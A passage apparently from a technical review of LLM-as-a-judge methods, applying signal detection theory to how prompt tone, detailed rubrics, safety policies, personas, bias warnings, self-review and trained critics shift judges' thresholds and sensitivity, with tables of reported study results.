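Leniency can also be close to the best policy. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges of answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. When the top three judges gave one-word verdicts, 60–65% of their errors were acceptances of wrong answers. About 68% of the answers were correct, as estimated from the test scores of the two models that wrote them. If the errors of the best judge, Phi-4, split the same way, it accepted about 94% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of 2.4 and a c of −0.38. The most accurate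 criterion for that mix of answers is −0.32, so making Phi-4 stricter would have added almost nothing to its accuracy.

### Rude and polite requests

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, varied only the tone of the prompt. Eight LLM judges scored 3,498 query-passage pairs from 0 to 3 on how well the passage answered the search query. Human assessors had already scored the same pairs. The scoring rubric was byte-for-byte identical in every prompt, and the text around it had one of five levels of politeness, from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to deferential, with three wordings of each.

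Zhang and Li measured agreement with the human scores by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used a version that penalises larger disagreements more heavily. To predict whether a tone would raise or lower kappa, they defined two quantities:

- The strictness bias Δ is the judge's average score under the neutral prompt minus the human average. Despite its name, a positive value means that the judge is more lenient than people.
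- The tonal drift D is the judge's average score under another tone minus its average under the neutral one.

The change in the judge's distance from the human average is then

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|.

If A is negative, the tone has brought the judge closer to the human average, and kappa should rise. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a strictness bias of +0.543, so a tone that lowered its average score by 0.2 would give an A of −0.2, and one that raised it by 0.2 would give +0.2. A tone that lowered the average by 1.2 would leave the judge 0.657 below the human average, giving an A of +0.114.

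DeepSeek was the only judge with a clear response. It became stricter under both the rudest and the most deferential prompts, and its kappa, initially 0.430, rose by 0.054 and 0.053 respectively. The other judges' kappas mostly changed by about 0.01. Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa fell by 0.047 under deferential prompts, but only because one wording cut it from 0.45 to 0.27. Two equally polite wordings caused no similar drop.

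Under the neutral prompt, all seven judges without built-in reasoning were more lenient than the human assessors. Across those judges and the four non-neutral tones, A and the change in kappa had a rank correlation of −0.80. Because both came from the same scores, Zhang and Li also calculated A on half of the queries and the change in kappa on the other half. The correlation was still −0.68 (p = 0.019).

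This is good evidence that the gains in agreement came from a change in severity. Sensitivity may still have changed, since a judge could move toward the human average while also getting better or worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The order of the passages is more informative about sensitivity, because a uniform shift in severity cannot reverse it. NDCG@10, which scores the ordering of the top ten results, never changed by more than 0.011 on average in 32 comparisons with the neutral prompt.

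Some reordering did occur, with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, ranging from 0.743 to 0.947. But a τ below 1 doesn't prove that the judge's evidence changed, because a scale of four scores produces many ties, and even a pure threshold shift breaks some ties and creates others. Zhang and Li don't claim that the reordering was harmless, because they set no limit in advance on how much would be.

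They also point out that the rude prompts discouraged explanation, so tone may not be the only cause of the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only judge with built-in reasoning, used 120% more reasoning tokens under the rude prompts than under the neutral one and agreed with people least. DeepSeek's gain depends on who supplied the labels, since the same stricter scores could have lowered its kappa against more lenient human assessors.

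### Detailed prompts and wrongful rejections

A prompt can make a judge stricter without asking it to be strict. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design graded the same 600 answers to very difficult questions, with access to the reference answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

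The mix of errors differed much more than the accuracy. Wrongful acceptances made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Both kinds of error can be calculated from these shares and the published error totals. Calculating d' and c also requires the share of judged answers that were correct, which the study doesn't give. The table assumes it was half, and each cell shows the shortest prompt first.

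| Judge | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 330 → 249 | 76 → 226 | 3.83 → 3.51 | −0.32 → −0.02 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 → 4 | 9 → 25 | 4.10 → 4.21 | −0.12 → +0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 → 18 | 7 → 18 | 3.90 → 3.76 | −0.32 → 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 → 30 | 12 → 10 | 3.64 → 3.77 | −0.24 → −0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 | 3.96 → 3.11 | −0.19 → +0.23 |
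| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 | 4.33 → 3.13 | −0.31 → +0.22 |

With the long prompt, gpt-oss 120b and GPT-5.5 accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more correct ones at nearly the same d', roughly as they would under a pure threshold shift. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, each rejected about 50 more correct answers without rejecting any more of the wrong ones. For the ten models together, d' fell by 0.3 to 0.4 and c rose by about 0.3, whether 20% or 70% of the answers were correct.

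The long prompt changed about 370 of 12,000 verdicts (3.1%) and added 69 errors overall, so it must have made about 220 correct verdicts wrong and corrected about 150 wrong ones. Because the corrections offset most of the new errors, average accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%.

The long prompt also changed the grading standard, which may explain the fall in d' even if the judges became no less discerning. It required judges to check the reasoning even when the final answer matched the reference, and to fail the whole response for one critical error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' consensus as the label wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed, and labelled the rest by hand. If most designs accepted a correct final answer with a faulty derivation, a judge that followed the long prompt and rejected it would be marked wrong. Distinguishing this effect from a loss of discernment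 would require independent labels for both the answers and the reasoning.

All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, which helps explain why overall accuracy changed so little. On another 124 answers, at least 90% of the designs agreed, but not all. Every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b on these 124 answers was a wrongful rejection, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrongful acceptance. The long prompt raised GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on these answers from 1 to 41, out of 248 verdicts.

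The long prompt helped in a separate task, in which the same models rated how toxic sentences were. Their average distance from the human rating fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. Much of the earlier error came from the scale, which ran from −3 to 3. The judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they took zero to mean neutral. The long prompt described every point on the scale, so at least part of its benefit was to move the judges' boundaries between scores closer to people's.

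### Strict and lenient safety policies

In safety evaluation, a judge often receives a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decides whether the agent acted safely. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same risks. The strict version might forbid "any violation", and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Five judges applied both policies to 200 records.

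| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

A moving threshold would produce this pattern, since everything that passes the strict policy should also pass the lenient one. But changes in one direction are weak evidence that the judge's underlying ordering of the records stayed the same, because a large shift in threshold can hide a large change in ordering. Suppose a judge passes 20% of the records under the strict policy and 80% under the lenient one, and its evidence under the two policies has a correlation of only 0.5. Out of 200 records, we would still expect fewer than two to pass the strict policy and fail the lenient one.

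Here the correct verdict also depends on the policy. People had labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues built their sample so that the two labels differed for half of the records. If the labels also differed for half of the 200 records, a judge that matched both sets of labels perfectly would change about half of its verdicts. Compared with that, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few. We can't calculate d' or c from these counts because they don't show whether the changes fell on the right records.

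Policies with the same meaning also produced different verdicts. Three people certified that each rewritten policy preserved the original's meaning, including its exceptions and burden of proof. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front still changed 6.4% to 9.1% of three judges' verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the same prompt was rerun. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, showed no such excess.

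Some of these accidental changes looked like threshold shifts. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and review dates, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Weng and colleagues suggest that such details make a policy seem stricter. A team that compares a strict prompt with a lenient one therefore also needs to test a rewording that should not affect the verdicts, to know how much of the difference comes from the instruction itself.

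### When a persona costs ten points of accuracy

The largest losses come from small judges. Laddha and colleagues gave five of their models a persona before each grading task. The strict persona was a highly critical academic reviewer who lowers the score when uncertain, and the lenient one was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. The judges saw a reference answer and marked the same 64,824 answers under each persona, either in one word or after reasoning. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

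| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | One word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | After reasoning | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | After reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

A badly placed threshold could explain the two biggest drops. If LLaMA-3.1-8B's errors without a persona were split between false acceptances and false rejections like those of the best judges, it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of 2.1 and a c of −0.41. Lowering c to −1.68 at the same d' would produce the accuracy seen with the lenient persona, and the judge would accept nearly every correct answer and 73% of the wrong ones. On the same assumption, Phi-4-mini's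 drop under the strict persona would require c to rise from −0.40 to +0.67, so that it rejected about a third of the correct answers.

A loss of sensitivity could explain these results equally well. If LLaMA-3.1-8B still accepted 93% of the correct answers and its false-alarm rate rose from 26% to 58%, its accuracy would be the same 76.6%, but d' would fall to 1.2. Laddha and colleagues don't report hit and false-alarm rates for each persona, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

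Laddha and colleagues' description of the errors suggests that LLaMA-3.1-8B lost some sensitivity under the lenient persona. It began accepting wrong answers that had plausible reasoning, as if asked whether the student had made a reasonable attempt. Judging the attempt relies on different evidence, which probably separates correct final answers from wrong ones less well. The scoring program may have added to the effect, because its rules would count a reply of "partially correct" as an acceptance. Phi-4-mini, by their description, second-guessed correct answers after reasoning at length, which fits a higher threshold better than a loss of sensitivity.

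Reasoning made three of the five judges easier to sway, widening the accuracy gap between their best and worst personas. The gap grew most for Phi-4-mini, from 1.1 to 11.7 points. It narrowed for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. With one-word verdicts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across six personas, so its threshold probably hardly moved.

The Qwen3-4B results are the clearest sign that a persona can do more than shift a judge's threshold. The strict persona improved this judge's accuracy by 1.5 points and the lenient one by 2.2, and the other four personas improved it too. In the equal-variance model, accuracy rises to a single peak as the threshold moves and then falls. If the strict persona had only raised the threshold and the lenient one had only lowered it, at least one of them should not have improved accuracy. Either both personas moved the threshold in the same direction,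 or having any persona made the judge more discerning.

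## Warning a judge about a bias, and asking it to review its own verdict

A judge given a strict persona is told to demand more from every answer. A judge warned about a bias is told not to reward a particular feature, such as length or citations, so its verdicts should change only where that feature is present. Whether the warning shifts the judge's threshold or makes it more discerning depends on which answers have the feature. Showing this requires adding one term to the signal detection model.

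### How much weight a judge gives to a cue

A cue is a surface feature that should not affect the verdict in the task at hand. Suppose that the judge's evidence for an answer is

evidence = q + b·x + noise,

where q is the answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer carries the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The number b is the cue weight. At a b of 1, a citation is worth as much to the judge as one standard deviation of evidence. An unbiased judge has a b of zero. If b is negative, the judge penalises answers for carrying the cue, which is called overcorrection.

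As before, let wrong answers have quality 0, correct answers quality d', and the judge a threshold of t. If every answer carries the cue, the cue raises the evidence for both groups by b. The judge then accepts correct answers at a rate of Φ(d' + b − t) and wrong ones at a rate of Φ(b − t). Its sensitivity is still d', and its criterion is t − b − d'/2. A warning that lowers b from 1 to 0 therefore raises the criterion by 1 and leaves sensitivity unchanged. On this batch, a strict prompt that raised t by 1 would produce the same acceptance rates, so the two could not be told apart.

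*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that researchers who study human perception face the same problem. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, a visual illusion and a change in rewards both shifted people's criterion in a two-choice task, but only the illusion affected how they reproduced what they had seen.

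The result is different if half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones carry the cue, because the cue then adds variation unrelated to quality. With a d' of 1.5, the AUC is 0.83 at a b of 1 and 0.86 at a b of 0, so removing the bias makes the judge somewhat better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If only the wrong answers carry the cue, the measured sensitivity is d' − b, which rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as b falls from 1 to 0, and reaches 2.5 if b falls to −1. If only the correct answers carry it, the measured sensitivity is d' + b and falls by the same amounts.

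The same correction can therefore raise measured sensitivity, lower it or leave it unchanged, and so can any other method that changes b, including removing the cue from the judge's activations. A claim that debiasing made a judge more discerning means little unless the researcher reports which answers carried the cue.

### Why a one-sided test rewards overcorrection

Most tests of bias use pairs of answers. Suppose the better answer has a quality advantage of 1.5, the evidence about each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge favors neither position. If both answers carry the cue, or neither does, b cancels out and the judge chooses correctly 86% of the time. The probability of a correct choice is Φ((1.5 − b)/√2) if only the worse answer carries the cue, and Φ((1.5 + b)/√2) if only the better answer does.

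| Cue weight b | Accuracy, cue on the wrong answer | Accuracy, cue on the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 64% | 96% | 80% |
| 0 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| −1 | 96% | 64% | 80% |

On a benchmark that always puts the cue on the wrong answer, the overcorrected judge in the last row would score higher than the unbiased one. If a warning moved a judge from the first row to the last, this benchmark would show a gain of 32 points, but the judge would be no more accurate on a balanced benchmark. The warning would also cause at least 32 collateral errors in every 100 pairs with the cue on the right answer, by turning correct verdicts into wrong ones.

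The most accurate cue weight depends on how often the cue accompanies the wrong answer. If this happens in a share p of the pairs where only one answer carries the cue, the best b is

ln((1 − p)/p)/d'.

The best weight is zero when p is one half. With a d' of 1.5, it is −0.92 when p is 0.8, and it falls without limit as p approaches 1, so a harsher penalty always scores better. When p is 0.4, the best weight is +0.27. A judge that ignored the cue would then be slightly less accurate than one that gave it a little credit, because the cue predicts quality in that set of answers.

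A bias can look like an improvement when it happens to favour the correct answer. In an example from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a Qwen3 judge compared two programs and wrongly preferred program B. When the researchers changed the prompt to favour position A, the judge correctly chose A and gave a coherent explanation.

Measuring both kinds of pair solves the problem. If W is the judge's accuracy with the cue on the wrong answer and R is its accuracy with the cue on the right one, then

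d' = (z(R) + z(W))/√2 and b = (z(R) − z(W))/√2.

For the judge in the first row of the table, these formulas recover d' = 1.5 and b = 1. W alone gives only the difference, d' − b.

### Three judges and seven biases

Yin, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) tested both corrections in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B A4B as judges, with 500 examples for each of seven biases. The standard prompt already included an instruction to be objective. The warning added a description of one bias and an instruction to disregard the cue. In self-review, the same model gave a verdict under the standard prompt, reasoned about whether the named bias had influenced it, and then decided again with that analysis in view.

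Yin and colleagues built the authority, confidence and formatting benchmarks themselves. They had a Llama model add fake citations, assertive wording or polished mathematical layout to the wrong answer. It also made the right answer casual, hedged or plain, so the two answers differed in two ways at once. In a manual check of 50 examples per bias, the rewriting preserved the facts.

The other four benchmarks come from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025). In the verbosity benchmark, the right answer to a maths problem is just the final number, averaging two tokens, while the wrong one includes working and averages 139. In the bandwagon benchmark, the prompt states that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer. In the sentiment benchmark, the wrong options are cheerful and the right one is gloomy. Six of the seven benchmarks favour overcorrection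 because the cue is always on the wrong answer. The exception is the position benchmark, which shows each pair in both orders.

These are the results for authority and position. RBD-8B, in the last column, is a separate model that Yang and colleagues trained to review verdicts.

| Measure | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-review | RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
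| Authority accuracy | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Authority accuracy | Gemma 4 | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Same verdict in both orders | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
| Same verdict in both orders | gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Same verdict in both orders | Gemma 4 | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

The warning produced its largest gains on authority. In terms of the pairwise model, it raised d' − b from 1.13 to 1.86 for Claude and from 0.04 to 0.95 for Gemma. These numbers don't show whether d' rose or b fell, or whether b fell below zero. Claude's scores fit all three of the following accounts, in which the accuracies for right answers with citations are calculated from the model:

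| What the warning did | d' | b | Citation on the wrong answer | Citation on the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcorrected | 1.50 | +0.37 → −0.36 | 79% → 91% | 91% → 79% | 85% → 85% |
| Removed most of the bias | 2.00 | +0.87 → +0.14 | 79% → 91% | 98% → 93% | 88% → 92% |
| Made the judge more discerning | 2.00 → 2.73 | +0.87 | 79% → 91% | 98% → 99% | 88% → 95% |

The confidence benchmark takes its questions from the same source as the authority benchmark, a test of common misconceptions called TruthfulQA. Claude answered 99.0% of the confidence questions correctly under the standard prompt. If Claude gives assertive wording no penalty, its d' on such questions is at least 3.3. Its cue weight for citations would then have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.4, still well above zero. The same calculation gives the other two judges positive weights as well. So the warning probably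 removed part of a strong authority bias without overcorrecting. This inference depends on the two benchmarks being equally difficult and on the judges not already distrusting phrases such as "indisputable fact".

Across all seven biases and three judges, the warning raised 13 of the 21 scores, left one unchanged and lowered seven. The formatting score fell for every judge, though only by two to four verdicts out of 500. This drop is slightly surprising, because penalising polished layout could only have helped on this benchmark.

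The authority warning also fits the benchmark closely. It tells the judge that an answer with citations may be false and that a casual or unsure one may be true, which is exactly how the benchmark's wrong and right answers differ. It does not mention that a cited answer may be right. A judge could follow the warning on this benchmark by choosing the more casual answer whenever it was unsure which was right.

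Every prompt required the judge to choose one of the answers, so the experiment could not detect the loss of resolution that *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found when judges could respond to such instructions by declaring ties.

Order consistency is a fairer test, because a judge that overcorrects toward the second position will change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, just as one that favours the first does. The warning raised consistency for gpt-oss and Gemma but lowered it by 1.8 percentage points for Claude, and self-review lowered it by the same amount for gpt-oss. Differences this small may be chance, since Claude's consistency after self-review is 91.8% in the main results and 92.6% in a follow-up experiment.

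One possible reason for Claude's fall is that the warning is written for judges that favour the first answer, and prompts them to reconsider whether the second might be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first answer, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-chat favoured the second. The same warning could make those two judges more biased.

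### What self-review repairs

Self-review raised 20 of the 21 scores, by up to 15 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that frontier models already encode knowledge of these biases but don't apply it unless prompted. They acknowledge earlier evidence that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, but argue that a bias is different because it is a systematic preference rather than a reasoning error.

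Under the standard prompt, Claude got 106 of the 500 examples in the authority benchmark wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, while self-review corrected only 28. In a typical self-review failure, the reviewing model identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still classed the verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. For example, one question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on autism had confirmed. The reviewing model described the research as fraudulent but still defended choosing the answer that repeated the paper's claim.

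The review prompt may have contributed to this. It told the reviewer to report bias only on clear and specific evidence, and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. It also asked why the judge had made its choice rather than whether the choice was correct. A judge can choose a false answer for a reason unrelated to the cue, so a reviewer could answer that question accurately without correcting the error.

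Yin and colleagues report that self-review did not turn any correct verdict into a wrong one on this benchmark. The scores are consistent with this, since the 394 verdicts that were already correct plus the 28 that self-review corrected make 422, or 84.4%. The warning corrected 62 verdicts, which would bring the total to 456, but its reported score of 90.6% corresponds to 453, so it must also have turned about three correct verdicts into wrong ones.

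However, self-review could do almost no harm on this benchmark. The correct choice was always the answer without citations, so a reviewer looking for authority bias had no reason to overturn a correct verdict. That mistake is most likely when the better answer has citations, and the benchmark contains no such pairs. A count of collateral errors is informative only if it includes them. It also has to track how many individual verdicts change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does when it measures the effect of an added cue.

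Some of the benefit of self-review may have nothing to do with bias. On the verbosity benchmark, Gemma's accuracy was 76.4% without the warning, 75.4% with it and 91.6% with self-review. The right answer to each problem on this benchmark is a bare number, so the judge has to solve the problem to recognise it. The standard prompt told the judge not to explain its choice, whereas the review prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gemma may have done the calculation during the review, which would improve its sensitivity on maths problems without removing its length bias.

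Two variants of the review prompt partly test this explanation. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, its verbosity accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. It reached 98.6% when the prompt named verbosity and 97.8% when the prompt defined all seven biases. So for Claude, at least, describing the bias mattered more than an extra round of thought. To settle the matter, a control would need to ask the judge to check the answer a second time without mentioning bias at all.

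Yin and colleagues also tested whether Claude was less likely to criticise its verdict when told the verdict was its own than when told it came from another model. The results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

### A trained critic, and a shortcut it could learn

Yang and colleagues doubted that judges could reliably criticise themselves, so they trained a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD). It reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis and concludes whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge decides again after reading the analysis. For training, a verdict counted as biased if the judge had been right before the researchers introduced the cue and wrong afterward.

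In every verbosity example, the shorter answer was right, so a detector could do well by objecting whenever the judge chose the longer one. Yang and colleagues trained a simplified detector only on yes-or-no labels, and it apparently learned this shortcut. It performed well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero when they rebuilt the verbosity examples so that the longer answer was always right. The full RBD, which had learned from written analyses, remained accurate on the rebuilt examples.

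The full RBD's effect on judges is harder to interpret. The published counts show how often each judge was right before Yang and colleagues shortened the correct answer, which is a natural limit on what removing length bias could achieve. These are the accuracies for five of the eight judges:

| Judge | Answers of similar length | Right answer cut to a number | Same, with RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
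| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.6% | 76.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.8% | 22.6% | 87.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 56.2% | 94.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.4% | 20.2% | 92.0% |

For GPT-4o, the RBD almost exactly restored the original accuracy, as a correction that brought b back to zero would. But LLaMA-3.1-8B was no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, and with the RBD it was right 92% of the time. Yang and colleagues' consistency figures imply that the RBD led it to the right answer on about 240 of the 263 problems it had originally got wrong, an improvement that removing a bias cannot produce.

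Either the RBD supplied information that the judge lacked, or it led the judge to prefer short answers. If LLaMA-3.1-8B's own d' stayed near zero, reaching 92% by preferring short answers would require a b of about −2. The RBD is built on a reasoning model and writes a comparison of the two answers, so it could well have solved these school-level problems and passed on the result. Its robustness on the rebuilt examples supports the first explanation. Running the judge and the RBD together on those examples would show whether the judge had become biased against long answers.

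The gains are smaller on benchmarks that Yang and colleagues did not build. The RBD-8B raised accuracy by an average of 37 points on their own verbosity set, but by one to two points on LLMBar and JudgeBench, two outside tests of judges. It lowered seven of the 32 individual judges' scores reported on those tests. A larger version with 14 billion parameters had average gains of about 5 to 11 points.

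In Yin and colleagues' experiment, RBD-8B lowered eight of the 21 scores. Five were on the new confidence and formatting benchmarks, for which it had no training. The other three were the order consistency scores, even though it had been trained on position bias. Gemma's consistency fell by 23 points.

A reviewer is more likely to do harm when the judge is already good. Claude was right on 488 of the 500 formatting examples before review, which left 12 errors to repair. After RBD-8B reviewed its verdicts, Claude was right on 475, so at least 13 correct verdicts had become wrong. Even a reviewer that repaired all 12 errors would make this judge less accurate if it also led the judge to reverse 3% of its correct verdicts, or about 15.

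Explicit warnings barely changed accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests. Telling LLaMA-3.1-70B to avoid a particular bias raised its verbosity accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6% and its bandwagon accuracy from 65.6% to 66.4%, and slightly lowered its sentiment accuracy. The larger gains in 2026 may be due to more capable judges, more detailed warnings or the choice of biases.

### Overcorrection in earlier work on social bias

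Asking a language model to remove its own bias began with work on stereotypes rather than grading. In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 15,556 multiple-choice questions about people from two social groups. One question is which of two students, one African American and one Caucasian, is hoping for an A, though the text doesn't give the answer. After the model answered, the researchers told it to remove bias from its answer and answer again.

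The researchers worried that the second attempt might make correct answers wrong, so they counted the changes in both directions. The second attempt corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 4.5%, or roughly 700 questions. Gallegos and colleagues reported in the 2025 version of the paper that overall accuracy rose from 69.8% to 82.1%. However, the right answer to all of these questions was that the text didn't give enough information, so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%.

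Liu, Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings*, ran the same kind of prompt on questions where the text gives the answer. GPT-4o's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 98.2% to 57.2% on questions about age, and from 78.3% to 30.7% on questions about religion. On age questions without enough information, its measured bias fell from 0.308 to zero, so a test using only such questions would have made the prompt look completely successful. The prompt seems to have made GPT-4o much more likely to answer that it couldn't tell, even when the text gave the answer.

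Liu and colleagues then tried a prompt with worked examples of how to tell the two kinds of question apart. GPT-4o's accuracy on age questions with a definite answer rose to 99.4%, and its bias on the others stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that GPT-4o got better at distinguishing the two kinds, though the examples closely resembled the test questions. The prompt failed in some conditions. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on age questions that required a short written answer fell from 90.6% to 60.6%.

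### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal a cue's effect

Instead of prompting the judge, an evaluator might try to estimate its bias from a large number of verdicts and subtract it. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone don't contain the necessary information. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a ranking, with added terms for the cue and for position. The probability that the judge prefers answer i, shown first, to answer j is

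σ(θ_i − θ_j + b(x_i − x_j) + κ),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is an answer's quality, x marks the cue, b is the cue weight and κ is the judge's lean toward the first position.

The proof is to add any number δ to the quality of every answer that carries the cue and subtract δ from b. The quality terms change by δ(x_i − x_j) and the cue term changes by −δ(x_i − x_j), so every predicted probability stays the same. For example, if a judge prefers a cited answer as often as an advantage of 0.5 would predict, the answer may be better by 0.5 and the judge unbiased, or the answer may be worse by 0.5 and the judge biased with a b of 1. Comparing the cited answer with other answers can't settle which is true, because its citation is present in every comparison. The data do determine κ, the position lean, because each answer can appear first or second.

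More data cannot solve this problem. Xu and colleagues held b at different values, refitted the rest of the model each time, and measured how well it fit the verdicts. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the model fit equally well at every value of b, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Statistical software will still return an estimate of b if the analyst supplies a prior (an assumption about likely values). With the usual prior, this model treats any part of an answer's apparent quality that correlates with the cue as bias. That is right if the cue is unrelated to true quality, but if the cue is length and good answers do tend to be longer, the correction removes some of their real advantage.

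Xu and colleagues' results follow this pattern. In one benchmark, they asked each judge to find the best five of 30 answers, where whether an answer had elaborate wording was independent of how many of its statements were true. The correction increased the share of the best five found by each of five inexpensive judges, with gains of 20 to 32 percentage points. LLaMA-3.1-8B's share rose from 50% to 82%. The correction made no difference to most of the stronger judges, which already found all five, and it lowered the share for Claude Haiku 4.5, which appeared to mildly prefer brevity, from 93% to 87%.

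The correction made results worse where length was a sign of quality. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human scores, the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers and tended to reward detail, the share fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping when the correlation between quality and the cue reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

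Choosing the right cue is also difficult. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate one, but it penalised obvious padding. A correction based on word count would treat elaboration and padding alike.

A one-sided benchmark has the same weakness even when the right answers are labeled. Adding δ to both d' and b leaves d' − b, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. Labels help only if the cue is sometimes on the right answer. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on LLMBar by using human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one set of pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, and barely changed on ordinary pairs (93% compared with 94%).

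Xu and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. One is to apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small number of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, though those trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate for a new set could be as high as 6%. Only 34% of the useful corrections passed with ten trusted comparisons, and 59% with forty. The check works without identifying b, because it tests only whether the correction improves the ranking.

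The other way to measure b is to write every answer twice, once with the cue and once without. When the judge compares the two versions, their quality cancels out, leaving only b and the position lean. Showing each pair in both orders separates these two, so the verdicts measure b directly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, four judges compared terse and elaborate versions of 15 answers, and some values of b fit the data better than others in every set. The estimate became more precise with more answers, which never happened when each answer appeared in only one version.

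This design could also test a warning. An evaluator would measure b before and after adding the warning, and a negative value afterward would mean the judge had overcorrected. To measure d' as well, the evaluator would need labelled pairs with the cue on the right answer in some and on the wrong answer in others. Yin and colleagues already had a model write citations into the wrong answers, so to complete their authority benchmark, an evaluator would only need to do the same with the right answers. The evaluator would still need to check the simple model, because in it a citation has the same weight wherever it appears. A judge that looks into each citation and discounts only the fake ones has no single b, so the evaluator would have to measure its verdicts on right answers with genuine sources separately.

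## Telling a judge to ignore citations, and the rise in ties

If a judge is allowed to declare ties, warning it about citations can make it stop rewarding them, or it can make it declare ties between answers that differ in quality. In September 2026 Zhao and colleagues published TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark that measures both effects.

### Four kinds of pair and five prompts

Each pair consists of a plain answer and one with source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence. Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and some come from FinQA, which requires calculations on financial data. The right verdict depends on the kind of pair:

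- Equivalent pairs have the same content, so the judge should declare a tie.
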